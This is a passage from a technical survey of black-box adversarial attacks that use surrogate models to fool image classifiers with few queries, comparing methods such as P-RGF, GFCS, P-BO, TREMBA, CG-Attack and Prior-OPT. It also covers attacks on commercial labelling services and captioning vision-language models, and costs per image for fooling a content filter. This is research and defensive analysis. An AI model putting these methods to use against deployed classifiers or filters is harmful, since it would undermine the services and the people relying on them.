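| P-RGF, original settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
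| P-RGF, retuned | 48 (99.90%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.00%) |
| ODS directions only, step length 0.2 | 117 (99.45%) | 91.5 (99.65%) | 275 (95.10%) |
| ODS directions only, step length 2 | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.90%) | 36 (98.50%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.90%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.60%) |

With four smaller surrogates instead of ResNet-152, the median number of queries on Inception-v3 fell to 9 and the success rate rose to 99.40%. Lord and colleagues report only medians, so the table can't be compared with the averages in the P-RGF paper.

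Much of the improvement comes from better settings rather than new ideas about surrogates. Changing P-RGF's settings to those of a later attack cut its median query count on Inception-v3 by two-thirds, and taking steps ten times as long cut the median for the ODS-only attack by almost nine-tenths. Lord and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks took steps that were too small when following their surrogates. They also found that some published attacks passed 299×299 images to surrogates built for 224×224 without resizing them, so the features were at the wrong scale for the surrogate. They corrected this for all the methods they compared.

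GFCS successfully attacked many images in fewer than ten queries, almost entirely with loss gradients. On images that needed both loss gradients and ODS directions, the ODS directions took roughly ten times as many queries. Targeted attacks relied more on ODS, and over half of the 1,000 images needed it at least once. With a tighter l2 budget of 5, GFCS was still the fastest on easy images, but with a single surrogate its final success rate was slightly lower than that of some slower attacks.

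### BASES

BASES, published in 2022, uses queries only to reweight an ensemble of surrogates. The attacker builds a perturbation that raises a weighted combination of the surrogates' losses, submits the perturbed image to the target, and uses the output to adjust the weights for the next perturbation. The search has one dimension per surrogate, whatever the size of the image.

Each query therefore tests a finished perturbation, whose pixel values the attacker has computed locally. However, the attacker can submit only perturbations that the surrogates produce. If no weighting of the surrogates' losses yields an image that fools the target, more queries will not help.

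### P-BO

A gradient describes how the loss changes near the current image, but an attacker can compute the surrogate's loss at any image in the permitted region without querying the target model. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) use the surrogate's whole loss function as the prior in an attack they call P-BO.

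Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the query results so far and uses it to choose the next query. The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For every possible image x, it gives a predicted loss μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the losses at two images are correlated, and the correlation weakens as the images get further apart. Each query therefore changes the predictions most for nearby images and reduces their uncertainty.

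Without a prior, the process predicts the same average loss everywhere until the first answers arrive. P-BO starts from λ·f′(x), where f′ is the surrogate's loss and λ is a weight. After T queries the model is

μ(x) = λ·f′(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − λ·y′)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

The vectors y and y′ contain the losses of the target and the surrogate at the T queried images, K contains the kernel values between those images, and k(x) contains the kernel values between them and x. The second term of μ corrects the surrogate's prediction using its errors at the queried images. The uncertainty σ(x) doesn't depend on the surrogate.

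The attacker starts with ten random queries, then repeatedly queries the image with the highest value of μ(x) + βσ(x), with β = 3 in the experiments. The first term favours images with a high predicted loss, and the second favours images about which the model is uncertain. The attacker finds the maximum by running 50 steps of PGD on their own computer, so consecutive queries can be on opposite sides of the permitted region.

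**Discounting a bad prior.** Cheng and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best possible loss, summed over all queries, has an upper bound proportional to ‖f − λf′‖, where f is the target's loss, f′ is the prior and λ is the prior's weight. The norm depends on the kernel and measures the size and roughness of the difference. In their example with linear losses, if the two gradients have length one and cosine α, the squared norm is proportional to 1 without a prior and to 2 − 2α with λ = 1. The full prior therefore makes the bound worse unless α is at least 0.5. At α = 0.1, it raises the squared norm from 1 to 1.8, while the best weight, λ = α, lowers it to 0.99.

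Since α is unknown, the attacker chooses the λ that makes the observed losses most probable. For a fixed kernel, this is a weighted regression of the target's losses on the surrogate's, after rescaling both to similar ranges. If the two sets of losses are unrelated, λ falls towards zero and the attack becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

The linear example also shows that a global prior can add information beyond the gradient only if the surrogate's loss is curved. A linear loss has the same gradient everywhere, so knowing the whole function is no better than knowing the gradient. The curvature is useful only if the target's loss curves in a similar way.

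**Results.** The CIFAR-10 test used all 10,000 test images, an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a limit of 1,000 queries and a wide residual network as the surrogate. The ImageNet test used 1,000 images, the same query limit and ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table gives average queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets. The corrected averages were calculated for this report from the reported figures, using Huang and Zhang's formula, which accounts for failed attacks.

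| Attack | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 | Corrected | Inception-v3 on ImageNet | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 206 (94.2%) | 252 | 194 (76.8%) | 323 |
| Plain RGF | 232 (86.9%) | 333 | 260 (54.5%) | 559 |
| P-RGF | 55 (98.4%) | 70 | 186 (72.9%) | 351 |
| Bayesian optimisation, no surrogate | 83 (99.6%) | 87 | 169 (89.2%) | 189 |
| P-BO, λ = 1 | 16 (99.9%) | 17 | 186 (60.8%) | 459 |
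| P-BO, adaptive λ | 15 (100%) | 15 | 115 (91.4%) | 115 |

P-BO did best on both targets, but the function prior explains less of its lead over P-RGF than the paper suggests. By the corrected averages, adding a surrogate gradient to plain RGF cut queries by 79% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on ImageNet, while adding a surrogate function to Bayesian optimisation cut them by 83% and 39%. These reductions are nearly the same, so most of P-BO's lead comes from Bayesian optimisation itself, which uses the results of all earlier queries, while P-RGF makes a new gradient estimate at each step.

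P-BO's successful attacks on CIFAR-10 took a median of 11 queries. The first ten queries are random, so at least half of these attacks ended by the first query that the surrogate guided. For those images, P-BO was close to a plain transfer attack preceded by ten unnecessary queries.

On ImageNet, the surrogate prior and low-resolution search provide some of the same benefit, as they did in P-RGF. When Bayesian optimisation already searched at low resolution, adding the prior saved only 13% to 24% of queries across the three targets and raised success rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. Square Attack remained competitive on MobileNet-v2, the easiest target. It averaged 95 queries, the same as full-resolution P-BO, and had a median of 17, compared with 54 for P-BO.

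Cheng and colleagues also attacked three captioning vision-language models from 2023, using a fourth, MiniGPT-4, as the surrogate. Each query returned the likelihood of a chosen word for the picture's main object, and the attack succeeded if the new caption contained neither that word nor a close equivalent. On 120 pictures, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255, P-BO succeeded on 91% to 97% and averaged 13 to 27 queries. Bayesian optimisation without the surrogate succeeded on 46% to 79% and averaged 58 to 96 queries. Setting λ to 1 worked nearly as well on two of the three models, which suggests that their losses were unusually close to the surrogate's.

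### When the gradient lies outside the surrogates' span

Most of the target's gradient usually lies outside the span of the surrogates' gradients, even when the attacks work. Yan and colleagues note that gradients from different networks are nearly perpendicular, so the shares of the target's gradient that they capture roughly add up. Five surrogate gradients, each with an alignment of 0.1, would together capture only about 5% of the squared length of the target's gradient. The attack can still make progress along that 5%, but it gets stuck when the share becomes so small that no available step raises the target's loss.

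On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues projected the target's gradient onto the space spanned by the gradients of up to nine surrogates. The surrogate gradients captured more of the target's gradient than the same number of random directions did, and the attack failed more often when they captured less.

Lord and colleagues tested this more directly by also running GFCS without the ODS fallback, so that the attack ended as soon as no surrogate's loss gradient helped in either direction. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the success rate dropped to 58.55% on VGG-16, 75.90% on ResNet-50 and 38.25% on Inception-v3. On most Inception-v3 images, the surrogate's loss gradient therefore stopped helping before the target misclassified the image. Using the four smaller surrogates raised the three rates to 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20%, so one surrogate often had a useful gradient when another did not.

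The fallback restored the success rate to at least 98.6% on every target. Evidently, two networks can respond to many of the same features even when the change that best pushes an image out of its current class differs between them. On Inception-v3, GFCS with one surrogate still failed on 1.4% of images. Lord and colleagues attribute these failures to the simple rule of accepting or rejecting one step at a time. Missing directions are not the main reason, because an attack that estimated gradients from ODS directions failed on only 0.05% of images. A 2020 preprint by Ma and colleagues had used plain RGF as the fallback for surrogate gradients, and Lord and colleagues attribute its much weaker results to the number of queries needed to search the full image space.

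The similarity also depends on the image, and is more than a fixed set of weak directions that networks share. Lord and colleagues tried using one list of directions for every image, which they built by extracting the principal directions from surrogate gradients over many images. Searching this list worked better than changing single pixels, but no better than using a standard set of smooth wave patterns, and GFCS was far more efficient than either. A surrogate is therefore useful mainly because the attacker can recompute its gradient at the current image.

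All the networks in the GFCS tests were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. The GFCS paper leaves open whether some kinds of network learn different responses. P-BO's results on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits the image into patches, partly answer this. With λ fixed at 1, the convolutional surrogate reduced the success rate from 77.5% to 43.9%. With adaptive λ, the rate rose to 83.6%, and the corrected saving was 32%, about the same as the 33% for the convolutional MobileNet-v2. The surrogate's loss was a poor estimate of the transformer's loss, but it still contained useful information.

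By the fifth guided query, λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.4 on ImageNet, and it was lowest on the transformer. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that ImageNet networks resemble one another less than CIFAR-10 networks do.

P-BO can still succeed when its surrogates don't help, because it then uses ordinary Bayesian optimisation over the whole permitted region. P-RGF has a similar safeguard in its random directions. GFCS can search only directions to which some surrogate responds. Subspace Attack depends on dropout to produce a new gradient, and without dropout it failed on 9.6% of images when using its weakest surrogates. BASES can change only the weights it gives to its surrogates.

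### PriSM and GRAPE

More recent work has added surrogates to search methods that do not estimate gradients. *PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) presents two such attacks. The first, TGEA, is an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations and repeatedly selects and varies the best ones. It first evolves the population on the surrogate, which requires no queries, and then continues on the target. The second, SGSA, modifies Square Attack by using saliency maps from the surrogate to decide where to place the squares. These maps mark the parts of the image that most affect the surrogate's loss.

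Ntais and Avgerinos report that both attacks used 30% to 60% fewer queries than uninformed baselines on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. TGEA had higher success rates, while SGSA used fewer queries. SGSA is especially relevant because earlier surrogate methods compared poorly with Square Attack. If the same saving applied to Square Attack's original average of 197 queries on Inception-v3, the average would fall to between about 80 and 140. Ntais and Avgerinos claim only that their attacks are competitive with others that combine surrogates with queries.

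*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) is a surrogate-free attack that fits a Gaussian process to the target's answers alone. A Gaussian process over the loss also implies a distribution over the loss's gradient, so the attacker can estimate slopes that no query measured directly. GRAPE makes five queries where they most reduce uncertainty about the gradient at the current image, then takes up to 30 steps. Each step follows the direction with the largest expected improvement, given that the direction does lead to an improvement.

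An earlier method chose the direction most likely to bring any improvement. This rule can differ a lot from GRAPE's. Suwandi and Yin give the example of two directions that both have a 97.7% chance of helping, although the expected gain along one is ten times that along the other. On MNIST, the earlier method averaged 827 queries and GRAPE averaged 216. GRAPE's rule with randomly placed exploratory queries averaged 371, so the choice of direction accounts for most of the reduction.

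On CIFAR-10, GRAPE averaged 341 queries, against 2,563 for standard Bayesian optimisation. P-BO averaged 14 to 19 there, but the protocols differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the surrogate. Suwandi and Yin allowed an l-infinity budget of 0.2, more than six times P-BO's, which should make the attack easier. They searched 1,024 dimensions instead of 3,072. They also counted each failure as 4,000 queries, the maximum allowed, while the P-BO averages exclude failures.

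The baseline results differ even more. In the P-BO paper, Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate needed only 81 to 93 queries on average and succeeded on at least 99.6% of images, despite the smaller budget. Counting each failure as 4,000 queries would raise the average by at most about 16. The Gaussian process settings may explain the difference. The P-BO experiments start the kernel's length scale, the distance over which losses stay correlated, at √D, and Suwandi and Yin cite evidence that a poor initial length scale can severely impair Bayesian optimisation in high dimensions.

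## Searching a learned generator's latent space (TREMBA)

TREMBA, which Huang and Zhang ran alongside P-RGF on handwritten digits, uses the surrogate only before the attack begins, whereas P-RGF and GFCS use it at every step. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns an image into a perturbation, until its perturbations fool the surrogate. The generator encodes each image as a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and produces the perturbation from that code. During the attack, the attacker uses the target's scores to adjust the code instead of the pixels.

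### Training the generator

The generator has two halves. An encoder E reduces the image x to a code z = E(x), and a decoder D expands the code into a perturbation:

δ = ε·tanh(D(z))

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no code can change a value in the image by more than ε. The perturbation therefore stays within the l-infinity budget without the projection step of PGD.

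Write s_j for the surrogate's score for class j before the scores become probabilities. For an untargeted attack, training adjusts the weights of E and D to lower a hinge loss:

L = max( s_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} s_j(x + δ), −κ )

The first term is the surrogate's score for the correct class y minus its highest score for any wrong class. It turns negative when the surrogate misclassifies the input, and training keeps lowering it until the wrong class leads by the margin κ. With κ = 0, training would stop as soon as the surrogate was fooled, and a perturbation that barely fools the surrogate may not fool the target. Huang and Zhang set κ to 200 and report that any large value works well. For a targeted attack, the first term becomes the highest score among the other classes minus the score for the class the attacker wants.

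### Searching the code

The attacker starts from the code that the encoder gives for the image, so the first query tests the generator's own perturbation. If it fails, the attacker runs NES on the code. Each round draws b random codes ν₁ to ν_b from a Gaussian distribution centred on z, decodes each one, adds the perturbation to the image and queries the target. The attacker computes the same hinge loss from the target's scores and moves z away from the codes that did badly:

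z ← z − (η/b) · Σ L(νₖ)·(νₖ − z)/σ²

Here η is the step size and σ is the spread of the random codes. Huang and Zhang used b = 20. Neuroscientists search image generators in much the same way, using a neuron's response instead of the loss.

The layer sizes of the ImageNet generator imply a latent code of 14×14×8, or 1,568 numbers, about 1% of the 150,528 values in the image. By the formula for random directions, a gradient estimate from 20 queries has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.11 with the true gradient in the latent space, compared with about 0.012 in the full image space. But the more accurate estimate helps only if the decoder can produce perturbations that fool the target.

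### AutoZOOM and the size of the search space

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) also searches a latent space but does not use a surrogate. It trains an autoencoder only to rebuild unlabelled images, then uses the decoder to turn short codes into perturbations. Tu, Ting and colleagues reasoned that adversarial perturbations often contain a faint outline of the wrong class, which a decoder trained on images might help to produce. As a simpler alternative, they enlarged a small pattern to full size by smooth (bilinear) resizing.

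Targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images took an average of 13,525 queries with the autoencoder and 14,229 with plain resizing, using codes of about 3,100 numbers. Without dimension reduction, the attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries. Nearly all the benefit on ImageNet therefore came from the smaller space rather than from what the autoencoder had learned. The autoencoder helped more on CIFAR-10, where attacks took 259 queries with it and 624 with resizing.

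Huang and Zhang's tests show that searching a smaller space can also make an attack worse. In their untargeted ImageNet attacks, AutoZOOM needed three to six times as many queries as NES on the full image. They removed AutoZOOM's rule for choosing how many samples to draw, and they imposed a strict l-infinity limit, whereas Tu and colleagues only penalised large changes. Even so, the result suggests that a decoder trained on photographs produces few of the perturbations that fool an ordinary classifier within a small budget.

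Huang and Zhang then shrank AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers. Its success rate fell from about 95% to between 64% and 72%, and its corrected average rose to more than 16,000 queries. They also matched the size of P-RGF's low-resolution space to that of TREMBA's code, and P-RGF needed more queries on three of the four targets. A small space is evidently not enough by itself. These tests don't show how much of TREMBA's advantage comes from the size of its code, because they changed only the competing attacks.

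### Results on ImageNet

The main tests used VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet together as surrogates. The l-infinity budget was 0.03125, the limit was 50,000 queries per image, and the target class in targeted attacks was "tench", a fish. The table gives corrected averages, and a "transferred start" is again an adversarial example made on the surrogates.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
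|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | | | | |
| NES | 924 | 1,255 | 1,235 | 872 |
| NES, transferred start | 441 | 827 | 838 | 733 |
| P-RGF, transferred start | 130 | 371 | 806 | 522 |
| TREMBA | 88 | 183 | 172 | 61 |
| **Targeted at "tench"** | | | | |
| NES | 12,283 | 14,418 | 12,538 | 10,276 |
| NES, transferred start | 6,854 | 8,737 | 8,627 | 9,375 |
| P-RGF, transferred start | 2,262 | 6,309 | 7,263 | 10,048 |
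| TREMBA | 853 | 1,206 | 1,124 | 1,210 |

TREMBA used 85% to 93% fewer queries than NES in both untargeted and targeted attacks. It succeeded on every image in the untargeted attacks and on 96% to 99% of images in the targeted ones.

The comparison with P-RGF is more informative, since both attacks used the same surrogates. In the untargeted attack, TREMBA used 32% fewer queries than P-RGF on VGG-19, a close relative of the surrogate VGG-16, and 88% fewer on MobileNetV2, which has no close relative among the surrogates. Huang and Zhang's explanation is that gradient methods produce noise-like patterns that depend on the particular network, while the generator learns features that many networks use. Its perturbations for "tench" contain fish scales, and those for bird classes contain feathers.

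Some of the gap comes from the number of samples used per step. Raising it from 20 to 50 cut P-RGF's average on DenseNet-121 from 806 queries to 427. TREMBA did best with 10 samples, averaging 150 queries, so it still needed about two-thirds fewer queries when both attacks used their best setting.

TREMBA saves queries through both a good first guess and its search, and which matters more depends on the attack. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, using the generator trained for 0.03125, TREMBA averaged 8 queries on VGG-19 and on MobileNetV2. A single NES update takes 20 queries, so at least 60% of these attacks must have succeeded on the first query, before any search. In those cases, TREMBA was acting as a very good transfer attack. The targeted attacks in the table averaged around 1,000 queries, or about 50 updates, so they relied mostly on the search.

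Searching the latent space also helped on MNIST, where P-RGF had failed. TREMBA needed 1,064 queries on ConvNet1, half as many as NES with a transferred start, and 1,359 on ConvNet2, where NES needed 5,428. TREMBA also had the highest success rate of the compared attacks on adversarially trained networks, though it failed on at least half of the images.

Huang and Zhang also compared TREMBA with CombOpt, an attack that uses no surrogate and treats the choice of +ε or −ε for each part of the image as a combinatorial problem. CombOpt averaged 499 to 569 queries in the untargeted attacks and 6,970 to 9,767 in the targeted ones. They did not compare TREMBA with Square Attack, which appeared twelve days later according to the dates Mahmood and Rathbun give.

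### The test on Google Cloud Vision

Huang and Zhang also attacked Google's commercial image-labelling service without knowing its training data or architecture. They limited the perturbation to an l-infinity norm of 0.05, used at most 500 queries per image, and counted an attack as successful if the service's top label changed.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 90% | 8 |
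| NES, transferred start | 70% | 114 |
| P-RGF, transferred start | 60% | 167 |
| NES | 70% | 245 |
| P-RGF | 50% | 324 |
| AutoZOOM | 20% | 410 |

The test covered only ten images because queries to the service were expensive. TREMBA succeeded on nine and NES on seven, too small a difference to establish that TREMBA succeeds more often. If the averages follow the paper's usual correction, NES's two additional failures also account for 111 of its average of 245 queries, but the remaining gap in queries is still large.

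Changing the top label is also a lenient test of an attack on a service that returns several labels. In Huang and Zhang's example, a picture of a shark, NES with a transferred start changed the top label, but the list was arguably still correct. TREMBA made the service label the same shark "green", and the other labels were wrong too.

### Costs outside the query count

The ImageNet generator was trained on 49,000 images from the validation set, and the attack was tested on the other 1,000. Training took 500 passes, or 24.5 million image presentations, each involving all four surrogates. The attacker therefore needs many images similar to those the target classifies, and labels for them if the attack is untargeted.

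A targeted attack also needs a separate generator for each target class, so an attacker would have to train 1,000 generators to be able to target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Huang and Zhang suggest that a single generator could take the class as an extra input, but leave this to future work.

Whether training the generator is worthwhile depends on how many images the attacker has. On VGG-19, TREMBA used about 11,400 fewer queries per targeted image than NES, which saves about $27 per image at the price quoted earlier for a content filter ($2.40 per thousand queries). These savings would quickly cover the cost of training for an attacker who wants hundreds of images classified as the same target class, but might not for one with a single image.

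### CG-Attack

TREMBA moves the centre of its random codes but keeps their spread fixed, and its decoder never changes after training. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue that transferring the full prior from the surrogates can mislead the search when the target differs in design or training data, so their method, CG-Attack, transfers only part of it.

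CG-Attack models the whole distribution of perturbations that are likely to fool a classifier on a given image. It uses a conditional normalising flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian random numbers into perturbations and gives each one's probability. To train it, the attacker adds random perturbations to many images, records the surrogates' loss for each, and fits the flow so that more damaging perturbations become more probable. The attacker therefore doesn't need to compute a large set of adversarial examples first.

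During the attack, the attacker keeps the flow's mapping fixed and uses queries to learn the mean and spread of its Gaussian inputs. The method assumes that the mapping is similar enough across classifiers for these few parameters to account for the differences. The evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES updates them, and the flow produces only low-frequency patterns to keep the search space small.

Feng and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each of the four networks was the target in turn, with the other three as surrogates. SignHunter, one of the competitors, uses no surrogate and searches for the signs of the gradient's entries. The table gives the average number of queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets, followed by corrected averages calculated for this report with Huang and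 Zhang's formula.

| Target | TREMBA | CG-Attack | SignHunter | Corrected: TREMBA, CG-Attack, SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 332 (100%) | 210 (97.3%) | 278 (100%) | 332, 475, 278 |
| GoogLeNet | 247 (96.7%) | 139 (100%) | 285 (100%) | 568, 139, 285 |
| VGG-16 | 196 (97.6%) | 77 (99.4%) | 219 (100%) | 431, 137, 219 |
| SqueezeNet | 272 (97.3%) | 133 (99.3%) | 316 (100%) | 535, 202, 316 |

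CG-Attack had the lowest raw average query count on all four targets. With failures counted, it still had the lowest average on three, and TREMBA did worse on all four than SignHunter, which uses no surrogate.

TREMBA's query counts here are also about ten times higher than the 8 to 27 that Huang and Zhang reported at the same budget. The targets, test images and surrogates differed, but all the networks were ordinary ImageNet classifiers of similar age. Since the medians were 81 to 131 queries, the generator's first guess failed on at least half of the solved images, whereas it usually succeeded in Huang and Zhang's tests. A less well-trained generator could explain this. Either way, the advantage over surrogate-free search depends heavily on how good the generator is.

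Feng and colleagues also tested CG-Attack with surrogates and targets trained on different data. On CIFAR-10 with shared training data, CG-Attack averaged 30 to 82 queries with a median of 1. When the surrogates were trained on five of the ten classes and the target on the other five, the average rose to between 104 and 137 and the median to 21. CG-Attack still needed fewer queries on a typical image than SignHunter, whose medians were 41 to 69. But it failed slightly more often than SignHunter on three of the four targets, and SignHunter had the better corrected average on those three.

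The methods ranked differently on Imagga, a commercial tagging service, where they tried to remove the original top three tags from 20 images within 500 queries. CG-Attack succeeded on 85%, TREMBA on 65% and SignHunter on 50%. Over its successes, CG-Attack averaged 76 queries both before and after correction, while TREMBA averaged 87 before correction and 184 after. This test is stricter than the one on Google Cloud Vision, but 20 images is still a small sample.

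### MCG and DifAttack

MCG, the meta-learned version of CG-Attack, uses the results of queries on earlier images to help attack new ones. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat each image as a task and train the generator on the surrogates so that it can adapt to a new image in a few further training steps. During the attack, they update the generator using the new image and the results of a few earlier attacks.

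MCG also adjusts the surrogate to reproduce the target's outputs on the queries already made, then uses the adjusted surrogate to improve the generator. This takes no queries beyond those the attack needs anyway. The number of queries for one image therefore depends partly on how many images MCG has already attacked. The generator can also supply the starting perturbation or the sampling distribution for another attack.

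DifAttack, published in 2024, separates the features that fool a classifier from those that determine how the picture looks. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) explains that the attacker trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to do this, then changes only the adversarial features during the search. AutoZOOM's autoencoder learns from clean images and is not trained to make this separation.

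Song and colleagues compared these attacks on ImageNet images with a limit of 100 queries. They included AdvFlow, which searches a pretrained generator without a surrogate, and their own attack, ASA. The table gives each attack's success rate, preparation time and computing time per image.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | MambaVision | Preparation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
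| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 11 minutes | 132 s |
| DifAttack | 46.7% | 17.2% | 23.9% | 17.2% | 1.4 hours | 198 s |
| CG-Attack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 13.4% | 4.3 hours | 730 s |
| MCG | 82.6% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 19.3 hours | 1,052 s |
| ASA | 94.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 77.9% | none | 26 s |

MCG's successful attacks on ResNet-50 took an average of 4 queries, so most needed only a few. The surrogate-based attacks did much worse on the three newer designs: ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network; Swin, a transformer; and MambaVision, which combines a transformer with another kind of sequence model. This may be partly because the surrogates matched these targets poorly. But AdvFlow's success rate fell just as steeply, which suggests that these targets are also harder to fool within 100 queries, whatever prior an attack uses.

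ASA searches over descriptions of natural changes to an image. A language model that can read images proposes a change of background, weather, material or colour, and an image editor makes the edit. One query then measures the margin between the target's scores for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The language model refines the kind of change that worked best, and the attack combines edits when doing so improves the result. ASA needs no surrogate because it uses the general knowledge in the language model and the editor as its prior.

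ASA has no perturbation budget, so its success rates don't show that a surrogate is unnecessary for small perturbations. It may repaint most of the picture, as long as the language model judges the result plausible and the main object unchanged. Its pictures scored about 0.8 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, while those from the other four attacks scored between 0.93 and 0.98.

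## Priors when the target reveals only a label (Prior-OPT)

P-RGF, GFCS and TREMBA all depend on observing small changes in the target's scores or loss between queries. A target that returns only its top class doesn't reveal these changes. Almost any small step leaves the label unchanged, so a finite difference is usually zero, and queries are informative only near the decision boundary.

Label-only attacks usually start from an image that the target already misclassifies, however far it is from the original, and shrink the perturbation while keeping the label wrong. Papers report the average length of the perturbation, called the distortion, after a fixed number of queries. This average includes images on which the attack didn't succeed.

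### Ray search and Sign-OPT

Ray search turns the attack into a choice of direction. The attacker looks from the original image x along a direction θ and measures the distance to the first misclassified image:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which the target misclassifies x + λ·θ/‖θ‖

In a targeted attack, the target model has to return the class the attacker wants. The best direction θ is the one with the smallest g, the distance to the boundary along θ. Although the label changes abruptly at the boundary, this distance usually changes smoothly as θ turns, so the attacker can estimate the gradient of g.

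Measuring g takes a binary search, in which the attacker queries the midpoint between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one on the same line, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, stop their ImageNet searches at a precision of 0.0001, which takes 14 queries from an interval of length 1. They report that a search typically takes tens of queries. At 20 queries per search, a single gradient estimate that measures slopes along 200 random directions would take 4,000 queries.

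Sign-OPT, an attack from 2020, needs only one query per direction because it uses only the sign of the change in g. The attacker turns θ slightly towards a random direction u and queries the image at the old distance g(θ) along the new direction. If the target still returns the correct class, the boundary is farther away in that direction and g has risen; otherwise, g has fallen. The attacker multiplies each random direction by its sign, adds up the results, and turns θ the opposite way.

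With q perpendicular directions in D dimensions, the expected squared cosine between Sign-OPT's gradient estimate and the true gradient is about (2/π)·q/D. Measuring the slope along each direction, rather than only its sign, would give q/D. Using only the signs therefore lowers the squared cosine by 36% but takes about 95% fewer queries.

### A surrogate prior for g

The surrogate has its own decision boundary and its own version of g, which the attacker can measure without querying the target. However, a binary search over labels doesn't provide a derivative. Ma and colleagues obtain one from the surrogate's scores. Let h(θ, λ) be the surrogate's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, at distance λ along θ. At the surrogate's boundary, λ₀, this margin is zero. If turning θ raises the margin at that distance, the boundary must have moved outwards. Keeping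 the margin at zero as θ turns gives

∇g(θ) = −∇_θ h(θ, λ₀) / (∂h/∂λ)

The denominator is a single number, and it is normally negative because the correct class's lead shrinks on the way to the boundary. The gradient of h with respect to θ therefore points the same way as the gradient of the surrogate's g. The attacker finds λ₀ by binary search on the surrogate, holds it fixed and computes an ordinary gradient of h to use as the prior. The alignment α is now the cosine between this prior and the gradient of the target's g.

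Targeted attacks complicate this, because a direction that leads to the desired class on the target model may never reach it on the surrogate. The attacker then uses the wrong class the surrogate returns slightly beyond the target model's boundary or, if it returns none there, the first wrong class along the line. The prior may then describe the distance to a class other than the desired one, which probably lowers α.

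### Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT

Ma and colleagues combine priors and random directions in two ways that both approximate the projection used in score-based attacks. The attacker first makes the s priors p₁ to p_s and the q − s random directions perpendicular to one another. One of the two methods, Prior-Sign-OPT, then applies the sign trick to all of them, giving each direction a weight of plus or minus one.

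Equal weights suit random directions because their slopes are all similarly small. For a 224×224 colour image, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.002 with the gradient. A prior with a cosine of α = 0.1 is about 50 times steeper, yet Prior-Sign-OPT gives it the same weight as a random direction.

Prior-OPT uses extra queries to correct this. It combines the random directions by their signs into one vector w of length one, then measures the slope of g along w and along each prior by binary search:

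v = Σ slope(pᵢ)·pᵢ + slope(w)·w

A useless prior has a slope near zero and so gets almost no weight. The attacker doesn't have to estimate α, which P-RGF requires. With one prior, q = 200 and 20 queries per search, an estimate takes 239 queries instead of 200.

For one prior and large D, the expected cosines with the true gradient are approximately

- Sign-OPT: √(2q/(πD))
- Prior-Sign-OPT: [α + (q − 1)·√(1 − α²)·√(2/(πD))] / √q
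- Prior-OPT: √(α² + (1 − α²)·[2(q − 2)/π + 1]/(D − 1))

The Prior-OPT expression is an upper bound, but the paper's lower bound is almost identical at these sizes. With D = 150,528, q = 200 and α = 0.1, Sign-OPT reaches √(400/472,898), or 0.029. Prior-Sign-OPT reaches (0.1 + 0.407)/14.14, or 0.036, much worse than the 0.1 from the prior alone. Prior-OPT reaches √(0.01 + 0.00084), or 0.104. The same formulas give the other rows below.

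| Alignment α | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.202 |

Prior-Sign-OPT is less accurate than the prior alone once α exceeds about 0.03. Ma and colleagues calculate that Prior-OPT is more accurate than Sign-OPT whenever α² exceeds about 2/(πD), which here means an α above 0.002. However, that calculation doesn't account for Prior-OPT's extra queries. If Sign-OPT used the same 239 queries on random directions, Prior-OPT would need an α of about 0.013 to match it, which is still low.

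At α = 0.1, the random directions use 199 of the 239 queries and raise the cosine only from 0.100 to 0.104, but removing them can stall the attack. Ma and colleagues removed them in targeted attacks on GC ViT, a vision transformer. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the distortion stayed between 51 and 54 from 2,000 queries to 20,000. With a second surrogate, it levelled off at about 38. Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, reached 13.2. A likely reason for the stall is that the surrogate's gradient depends only on θ, so if no step along it shortens the distance, θ stays the same and the next prior is identical to the last. GFCS had a similar problem without its fallback directions.

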